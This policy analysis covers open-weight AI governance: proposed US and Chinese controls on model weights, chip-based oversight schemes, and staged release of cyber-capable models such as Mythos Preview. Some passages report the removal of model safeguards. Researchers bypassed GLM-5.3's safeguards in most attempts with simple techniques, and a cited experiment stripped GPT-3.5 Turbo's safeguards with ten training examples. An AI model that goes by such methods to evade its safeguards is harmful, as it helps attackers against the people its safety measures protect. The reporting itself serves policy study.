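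Amodei's case against an import ban is convincing. People who want to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so restricting which models those businesses can use would do little to stop them. He is more worried about an authoritarian government building the most powerful models, and says the most dangerous one might be a secret military model. He therefore wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, deter large-scale copying of American models through distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

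An import ban would have protected Anthropic from cheap Chinese competitors, so Amodei's opposition to one went against the company's commercial interests. That makes it more credible than his support for measures against distillation, which would also hold those competitors back. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds the cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It recommends regulating models by their capabilities, whether or not their weights are public. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* likewise argues that the government should include open-weight models in any risk assessment programme.

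A separate proposal would have restricted what American developers publish. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that this would not slow China and would lead other countries to adopt Chinese models. If American open models disappeared, the governments and universities that build on them would probably switch to Chinese ones. Chinese models had accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, and developers had made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

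This argument relies more than any other in the July debate on other countries' wish for sovereignty, although its purpose is to preserve American influence. The download figures give it only limited support. They show that Chinese models are popular, but many downloads never lead to a working product, and the figures cannot show how users would react to a restriction that has not happened. A government that uses a small American model for translation might keep using its existing copy.

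### What a ban on Chinese weights would involve

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty. A ban's effectiveness would depend largely on whom the government tried to control.

Import controls would be easiest to enforce against large companies, which have lawyers and auditors and would mostly obey. Cloud companies could stop selling access to Chinese models, and Hugging Face could block American visitors from downloading the weights. But anyone could still download them from a foreign site. NTIA noted in 2024 that a state that prohibited open weights would have to block websites in countries that allowed them. The government would also have great difficulty finding copies on private computers.

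Commerce might try to use its existing rules on communications technology from foreign adversaries, under which it banned the sale of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. But those rules rest on an emergency powers law that protects the exchange of "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that protection when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Opponents of a ban could argue that model weights distributed for free deserve the same protection.

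A ban on Chinese models would also make some American organisations less secure. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate its July 2026 break-in. Under a ban, the company would have had to use a weaker American open model or wait for special access to a closed one. The risk of political bias or hidden sabotage in Chinese models is a better reason for restrictions, but it mostly concerns sensitive uses. The government could keep Chinese models out of ministries and power stations without banning them everywhere.

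The United States had not settled its policy by the end of the summer. In August the White House published a national security strategy for science and technology that listed 15 critical areas. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the strategy mentioned neither open weights nor open-source software, although the White House science office was still due to publish a separate plan for AI. In November the Lawfare analysis still discussed a ban as a hypothetical. As of early December 2026, the United States was tightening controls on computing power, including Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, but had no general ban on publishing or downloading weights.

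### Whether restriction pushes the danger out of sight

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open weights may move the danger to places where nobody can see it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is particularly concerned with poorer countries. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with GPUs. If governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use unauthorised tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to providers outside Western rules.

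The evidence for this displacement is suggestive but indirect. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people get around workplace bans, but it did not cover national restrictions on weights. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. This is good evidence that smugglers can evade chip controls, but it counts against Gomes's own proposal that governments rely on those controls.

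A restriction would not necessarily increase hidden use. The developer of an open-weight model already cannot see what people do with private copies, so a restriction cannot make that use less visible to the developer. It hides use only when people move from a host that keeps records to a private copy. Suppose 700 organisations use a Chinese model through American hosts that keep records, and 300 run it themselves. After a ban, 600 of the 700 switch to hosted American models and 100 download the weights. If the other 300 ignore the ban, the number of organisations with hidden use rises from 300 to 400. If 150 of them obey and also switch to hosted American models, it falls to 250. Nobody has measured which result is more likely.

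Hidden use is not necessarily dangerous. Most of those 400 organisations might be summarising documents, and a restriction that increased hidden use could still reduce harm if it kept the strongest models from a few dangerous people. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset some of the gain. This modest argument is reasonable, and it gives governments a good reason to offer affordable monitored access when they restrict anything, but not a reason to publish every model.

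### The comparison with encryption

The best historical support for Gomes comes from American export controls on encryption, which turns a message into code that only someone with the right key can read. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export only products with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible keys on computers at several institutions. A 128-bit key, which American customers could use, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

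The controls could not keep strong encryption in the country. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years but brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which volunteers could scan into computers overseas. Foreign companies also sold their own strong encryption. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

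In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption that the policy had left behind, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it. But the controls did not fail completely, since they probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption abroad by several years, which was valuable to intelligence agencies.

As with PGP, anyone can copy published weights, and no one can recall the copies. The comparison is much weaker for models that have not been trained yet, because training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of money, whereas one skilled programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics on a home computer. Anthropic's case for chip controls relies on this difference. Amodei argues that China can make only a limited number of chips, so it cannot build more powerful models than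 the United States without American ones.

The smuggling case shows that chip controls can slow the training of new models far more than the use of published ones. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, $160 million buys about 3,200 to 5,300 accelerators. That is at most about a twentieth of a 100,000-chip training cluster, so even this large smuggling operation would not have supplied enough chips to compete at the frontier. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3, so the same chips could run at least 50 copies of a system that size.

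US chip export controls have not kept the best Chinese open-weight models more than about three months behind the frontier. Amodei attributes part of China's progress to distillation, and Moonshot's efficient designs probably helped too. The controls may still have prevented China from taking the lead, but their effect is hard to judge without knowing how far Chinese companies would have got with unlimited chips.

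Chip controls also become less effective over time, because models of a given ability get cheaper to run. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold, according to figures Gomes cites. A model with a dangerous ability that needs a data centre today may run on an ordinary office server in a few years. Chip controls can give defenders time to prepare, but they cannot keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely.

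### Governing the hardware

Gomes proposes keeping weights widely available and building safety checks into the chips that train and run them. The most ambitious design, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), would put a chip and a small supervising processor inside a tamper-proof case. The processor could confirm that a training run had used less than an agreed amount of computing power without revealing the model or its data. Its owners could update the rules, and updates could require the consent of several governments.

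To begin with, Gomes suggests three rules:

- chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size
- the most capable models would run only on approved hardware, which would prevent unauthorised copies
- chips would report regularly to a licensing authority, and would lose some of their abilities if they failed to do so

The record of large training runs is the most promising of these, because frontier training needs many chips in one place and few companies can make those chips. It would help governments check whether a developer had crossed an agreed limit, even if the developer later published the weights.

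The rule against unauthorised copies is difficult to combine with open weights. Gomes says that these rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but a published file that ran on ordinary chips would defeat the rule, and one that ran only on approved machines would not be open in the usual sense.

The proposal also does little about people who remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this to OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. A training run that small would fall below any sensible threshold for keeping records. Someone with a private copy of a model could also remove its safeguards on an old chip that has no supervising processor.

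Existing chips would stay in use for years, and the technology for new ones is immature. Current systems that protect a computation from the machine's operator mostly run on ordinary processors. In tests that Gomes cites, GPUs were on average 12 times as fast as those processors, so the protected systems are practical only for fairly small models. FlexHEG would have to bring the same protection to the large GPU clusters that frontier models need.

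For a state that wants sovereignty, the regular reports to a licensing authority are the biggest problem. A ministry that downloaded a model to escape a foreign kill switch would not want its chips to have one. Gomes recognises this danger and proposes requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, along with public records, independent audits and rules that expire unless governments renew them. Regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN would do their own checks, so poorer countries would not have to rely on American or European inspectors.

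These protections would make the system fairer, but they depend on the cooperation of very few companies and governments. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC makes them, so Washington would have great influence over any supervising processor, whatever the formal voting rules. China would have a strong reason to use its own chips instead. Other countries might accept the system if it gave them access to chips they could not otherwise buy, particularly if existing licences kept working offline during a dispute.

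## China's draft export controls and the supply of open weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding the most capable models to its list of controlled technology exports. The draft would not affect copies that people already have, and it provides for quick approval of new open releases. But a Chinese laboratory would need a licence before publishing a model near the frontier, so foreign governments that rely on the next release would depend on a Chinese ministry to approve it.

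### Why Chinese laboratories publish weights

One reason Chinese laboratories release open weights is a shortage of chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that these laboratories, particularly start-ups, have too little computing power because of American export controls and a lack of capital. A company without enough data centres to serve the whole world can still gain users globally if those users run the model on their own machines. Open weights also attract customers who would never send documents to a server in China. Alibaba has a further motive, because it sells the cloud computing that many users of its Qwen models need.

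The Chinese state gains as well. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, describes two processes that reinforce each other. In the first, cheap open models attract developers, whose work improves the models and brings in more users. In the second, Chinese factories, logistics firms and robot makers use the models and collect data that helps train better ones. The commission's job is to look for risks from China, so it has some reason to stress how well the strategy works. But the second process fits China's official "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and public services.

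Adoption abroad has grown quickly. Stanford's brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers with 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of new modified models on the site were built on Chinese models. In the summer of 2026, Just Security put the Chinese share of downloads at 41%, which suggests further growth, although the two sources may count downloads differently.

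### What the draft would control

China has kept a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Announcement No. 48 (2026), from the commerce and science ministries, proposes 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. According to the commerce ministry's published answers to reporters, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

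The technical thresholds are in an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) and Rong (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*, go through item by item. The entries that matter most for AI models are these:

| Technology | Proposed status | What brings it under control |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Restricted | At least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking |
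| Large models trained on "important data" and offered as a service | Restricted | The data, whatever the size of the model |
| Large models trained on "core data" and offered as a service | Prohibited | The data, whatever the size of the model |
| Advanced AI agents | Restricted | For example, coordinating at least 60 agents or using at least 200 outside tools |
| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The intended use |
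| AI that finds software vulnerabilities | Restricted | What it does |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | What it does |

"Important" and "core" are categories in Chinese data law, and core data is the more sensitive of the two. A large model needs to meet only one of the three criteria in the first row. A note in the annex bases the top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, so a smaller model's status could change from month to month as competitors overtake it.

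The Chinese draft uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations as the American AI Diffusion rule but treats publication differently. The American rule covered only closed weights, so a company could avoid it by publishing its model's weights. The Chinese draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, but a company would need a licence to publish a new model above the thresholds.

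Open releases would need an automatic licence, which the authorities are supposed to grant without weighing each case. The commerce ministry says approval would come almost as soon as the company declared the export. Other ways of supplying a model abroad would face different rules.

| How a foreign customer gets a restricted Chinese model | What the draft requires | Who could cut the customer off later |
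|---|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface | No export licence | The Chinese provider |
| From a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | A licence, which may be automatic | The Chinese provider |
| As a private copy on the customer's servers | A licence | Nobody, unless the contract allows it |
| By downloading weights published in future | An automatic licence for the developer | Nobody |
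| By downloading weights that are already public | Nothing | Nobody |

Hosted access is the easiest form of access for a Chinese company to sell and gives the customer the least independence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that this would let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government monitored transfers of the underlying technology.

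The draft would make it harder for a developer to supply a private copy to a known recipient than to release the weights worldwide, which is odd from a safety point of view. Suppose that Moonshot has an unpublished model above the thresholds and a ministry in Kenya wants to run it on its own servers. Moonshot could apply for a licence to deliver a copy under contract, and the authorities might refuse. But it would automatically get a licence to publish the weights for everybody, including the ministry and any criminal who wanted them.

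### The registration duty

One part of the announcement took effect at once, on 16 October. Companies must now register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, until a final catalogue comes into force. This duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. It also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October. Companies must judge for themselves whether the duty applies.

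Registration gives the government information it did not automatically have before, though it is not a licence. The company has to name the recipient and destination country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the deal's value. These requirements suit a patent sale better than an open release, which has no particular recipient or destination.

DeepSeek and MiniMax have shown that a company can complete the process. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported within a week of the announcement that both had registered and had gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax confirmed its registration in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing on 23 October, according to Token Runner.

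The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. They had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue by 28 October, when Token Runner checked their pages. Some questions about the licences were still open. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft, quoted by Yuyuan Tantian, say companies now want clearer instructions on how to comply.

### Kimi K3 and a successor of the same size

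Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, above the 2 trillion threshold, so it would be a restricted model even though its training probably took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But Moonshot has already published the weights, so they fall under the exemption for public technology. Rong reaches the same conclusion about Kimi K3 and the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. A government that has downloaded either model could keep using it, and so could one that downloads it next year.

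The exemption for the weights covers only what is public, and Moonshot has kept Kimi K3's training data and much of its own engineering knowledge secret. If a foreign state paid Moonshot to teach the state's engineers how to build such a model, the exemption would probably not cover that teaching. The draft would therefore protect a state's ability to use Kimi K3 but give Beijing a say in whether that state could learn to build a replacement.

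If Moonshot trained a successor, also with 2.8 trillion parameters, after the draft became law, the new model would be restricted from the day it was finished. Moonshot could sell hosted access to foreigners without an export licence, but it would need an automatic licence to publish the weights. Once the weights were public, the exemption would apply to the successor too. The government could therefore control an open release only until publication, after which neither it nor Moonshot could recall the weights.

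A model with fewer than 2 trillion parameters could still fall under the draft controls if it ranks among the world's top ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong counts it in the top ten, so it falls outside the draft only because it was published earlier. A laboratory could keep a new model below 2 trillion parameters and publish it after it drops out of the top ten, but by then far fewer people would want it.

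Moonshot has already published a successor under the temporary rules. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and, according to Raschka's comparison of open and closed models, published the weights on 4 November, almost three weeks after registration became compulsory. The model later led the open-weight ranking, so registration did not prevent the most important Chinese release of the autumn. This is encouraging for foreign users, but the release did not test the licences that are supposed to replace registration.

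### Safety, industrial policy or bargaining power

The commerce ministry gives safety as its main reason for the AI controls. It says that AI able to write and alter malicious code could attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger everyone if non-state groups got hold of it. Reuters reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Beijing, and Chinese companies soon began publishing the weights of models of comparable ability, which gave officials further reason to worry.

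EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes the clearest case, GLM-5.3. Z.AI released the model in August and published its weights two weeks later. CAISI found it better at hacking than any other open-weight model it had evaluated, and about four months behind the American frontier. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview. Z.AI said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected late in training.

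As written, though, the draft would do little about such a model. GLM-5.3 is exempt because it is already public, and its successor could get an automatic licence. The ministries could in theory treat a general-purpose model that writes good malware as prohibited malicious-code technology, but that would block the export of most of China's best programming models, and the ministry says it wants to encourage such exports.

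The thresholds for large models are also a poor measure of danger, since a model that slips from tenth place to eleventh is no safer than before. Releasing the eleventh model could add risk even though ten better ones exist, because many of those are hosted with filters that a private copy of the eleventh would not have. The data rules protect Chinese secrets that a model may have absorbed, which is a reasonable security aim but has little to do with the safety of people outside China.

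Industrial policy explains more of the text. The same announcement covers solar panel manufacturing, and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes a solar company chairman who welcomes controls because they would shift competition "from price to quality and value". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), also from state media, cites analysts who want to prevent an outflow of core technologies. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced. That policy fits protecting a lead better than preventing harm, because a tool for attacking hospitals can remain dangerous long after it becomes outdated.

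The case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, supports the same conclusion. As Rong recounts, the company moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies began an investigation within two weeks and blocked the purchase in April 2026. The announcement now requires companies to register before a listed technology comes under foreign control, so officials would learn of a similar sale before it happened.

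Some evidence also suggests that China wants bargaining power. The draft appeared shortly after Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, when the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports a warning from Wendy Cutler, an expert on Asian trade, that the draft showed how fragile the truce was and that Washington might retaliate. Rong calls the list a bargaining chip in negotiations over AI governance. Yuyuan Tantian, which is closer to the government, says the system will let China intercept particular transfers and gain more influence over international rules.

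Work on the draft began in the first half of 2026, well before the visit, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI) since June. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable models inside China and, according to CNAS, even barring public release. The October draft is much closer to the mild end of that range. Beijing could have chosen a harsher version if its main purpose had been to frighten Washington.

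China may not need to choose among these aims, since the same licensing system can serve all of them. Farrell and Newman argue that a government needs laws and agencies as well as important companies before it can cut others off. China already had the companies, and the catalogue would give it a legal procedure for stopping an open release, whatever its designers intended.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary from CNAS, examines the consequences for other countries and describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. The shift is only potential because the automatic licence would allow releases to continue for now. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow, but is not doing so. She thinks a stop would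 hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own industry. That gives China leverage, but its companies would also lose foreign users and the free improvements those users make.

### The American rule on remote computing

The United States could reduce the supply of Chinese open weights by limiting access to chips, without restricting publication. American law had kept advanced Nvidia chips out of China, but Chinese laboratories could rent them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

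The rule could make Chinese releases less frequent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. Rong reports that Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. A company about to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate such a problem, which makes the estimate somewhat more believable. This is still a worst-case forecast, and licences, Chinese chips or more efficient training could soften the effect.

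A delay matters to foreign users because a downloaded model falls further behind every month until the next one arrives. Suppose each new open model matches what hosted models could do three months earlier, and a new one appears every six months. A state that always uses the latest release is then between three and nine months behind, or six on average. If releases come only once a year, it is between three and 15 months behind, or nine on average. Less computing power might also make each new model weaker, which would widen the gap. Several laboratories publish at different times, so one company's delay would have a smaller effect than this, but the rule applies to all Chinese laboratories.

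Slower releases would give defenders more time to prepare, but they would also leave dependent states with older models to defend themselves with. Those states would have had no influence over the decision, which would be made in Washington.

### How far a state can rely on Chinese releases

A state that uses Chinese open weights should distinguish between the model it already has and the one it hopes to get. Neither the October draft nor the American chip rule poses much threat to the model it already has.

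Future open-weight releases are much less certain. Beijing could tighten the licences, Washington could restrict access to computing power, and the companies could decide that giving away their best models no longer pays. Gradient Flow advises users to stop assuming that every future Chinese release will be open. The uncertainty matters most to governments whose national models are built on Qwen.

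American open models would limit the damage from Chinese export controls. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a state that had to switch to it would have lost less than three months of progress. That would hardly matter for translating letters or searching documents. But the gap could grow if American companies had less reason to release open models once their Chinese rivals had stopped. Meta has already kept a model closed because of safety concerns.

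Besides storing the weights it uses, a ministry can prepare for a halt in supply by keeping its own fine-tuning data and tests, which it can use to adapt a model from another country. Switching may still take work, since prompts, tools and safety filters that work with Qwen may work badly with another model.

China also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it backs. A government that joined might get private copies or technical help that others could not. It would have to stay on good terms with Beijing to keep receiving them, much as America's allies had to wait for Washington to restore their access to Fable.

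The licence could still improve safety. The ministry could require a laboratory to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons before granting a licence, and could delay publication if the results were bad. The United States has no comparable check on open weights. Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing a frontier model costs far less than training one, so many institutions could do it. But if licences were automatic and required no safety test, the Chinese government would learn what its laboratories were about to publish without reducing the danger to everyone else.

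## Staged release when comparable open weights exist

A developer that keeps its weights private can choose who uses a new model first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar tool. About five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model with comparable hacking ability, which ended the defenders' head start at a time Anthropic could not control.

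### The steps of a staged release

Developers often skip or combine steps, but a full staged release looks roughly like this.

| Step | What it is for | What changes once comparable weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests the model | Finding dangerous abilities while retraining is still possible | Nothing |
| Outside experts or officials review it | A check by people who do not profit from the release | They can still find faults, but a delay no longer keeps the ability from attackers |
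| A few trusted users get access | Letting defenders repair their systems first | Defenders lose their exclusive tool |
| Other users can apply | Reaching more defenders while keeping a record of who has access | People who would fail the vetting can use the open model |
| Everyone gets access, with safeguards | Spreading the benefits while blocking harmful requests | People can take blocked requests to the open model |

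Staged release became well known in 2019, when OpenAI used it for GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news and spam, so in February it published a small version with 124 million parameters and held back the full version with 1.5 billion. It published larger versions in May and August while outside researchers studied how well people could detect the model's writing. It released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

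Two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's staged release took nine months, but a model of that size was publicly available after six. Its early release seems to have done little harm, so GPT-2 is a poor guide to what happens when the withheld ability is dangerous.

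Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, later set out a scale of release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). It runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted apps and APIs to downloadable and fully open models. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends the paper for treating openness as a matter of degree, which also depends on licences, running costs and access to data. A developer can use the scale to choose how to release its own model, but how much protection that choice gives depends on what other developers have already published.

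### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its limited release, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

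Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, written on the day of the announcement, independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed. It said that the bottleneck was now verifying, reporting and repairing them, so the number found overstates how much safer the software had become.

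On the same day, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, without naming them. They included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects many people quickly, but it favours large suppliers over, say, the tax office of a small country. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, and 200 partners are at most about 0.1% of that number.

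Access has since widened, though the US government's June directive interrupted it and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply through two verification programmes, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. The price has fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens and from $125 to $40 per million output tokens. As with Fable, users normally have to accept 30 days of data retention.

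### Government review before release

In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the review examines certain closed models for cyber risk and has reportedly not covered open ones so far. Officials may know about threats that a company does not, so the review could catch real problems, but it leaves out open models, whose release cannot be reversed.

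Reviewing Chinese open models would be harder. It would still be possible, because their developers often host a model for a short time before publishing its weights. Moonshot planned an 11-day gap for Kimi K3, which gave British and American testers time to publish a preliminary assessment. Z.AI left two weeks for GLM-5.3, but CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, after the weights were out. Even quick testing protects people only if the developer is willing to act on the results.

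A review can also shorten the head start it is supposed to protect. If officials hold a closed model for 30 days and defenders cannot use it in the meantime, the defenders lose 30 days of that head start while rival developers keep working.

### How long the protected period can last

The protected period runs from the day trusted users get a model to the day anyone can download a comparable one. It therefore cannot be longer than the capability lag, counted from that first trusted use. Most published measurements start later, when a closed model becomes available to the public, so for them

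protected period = time restricted to trusted users + lag after public release

Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index 64 days after Fable 5.1 became public. If trusted users had received a model of that ability 60 days before Fable 5.1's public release, the protected period would have been 124 days. The relevant lag for staged release is the one on the day the open weights come out. The 93-day figure for early December instead measures how old the best open model's abilities had become, and it grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

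The period can end sooner if somebody steals the weights or a rival hosts a similar model with weak safeguards. Anthropic had a rival at the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen.

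Z.AI's GLM-5.3 probably ended the protected period for Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". The researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came from only one company, but its weights were public only about three months later.

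Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in describing an open rival as dangerous. Other testers broadly agree about GLM-5.3's ability, but agree less about whether it matches Mythos Preview. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed models.

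*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) places GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the model's August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, while counting back from the mid-October analysis gives roughly the time Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview at building attacks but fall slightly short on a wider set of hacking tasks.

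### Why measurements of the lag differ

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
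| AISI, summer 2026 | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro is behind depend partly on the choice of tests. It looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish. CAISI chose its tests in advance, included some that outsiders could not have practised on, and found a gap of eight months. V4 Pro scored 97% against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition, but 44% against 78% on a private programming test and 32% against 71% on hacking challenges. A developer can raise its scores on a known test without improving as much at unfamiliar work, which is what attackers and defenders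 mostly do.

To combine such results, CAISI used a method from school testing. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI scores models on a scale where a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, so on a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

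The gap between open and closed models tends to be larger on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, but when working through a simulated company network, it matched only a model that was almost seven months old. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

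The lag also changes as new models come out. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of three months as of October 2025 and four as of May 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Raschka's figures for individual releases since 2024 range from 64 to 175 days, with no obvious trend.

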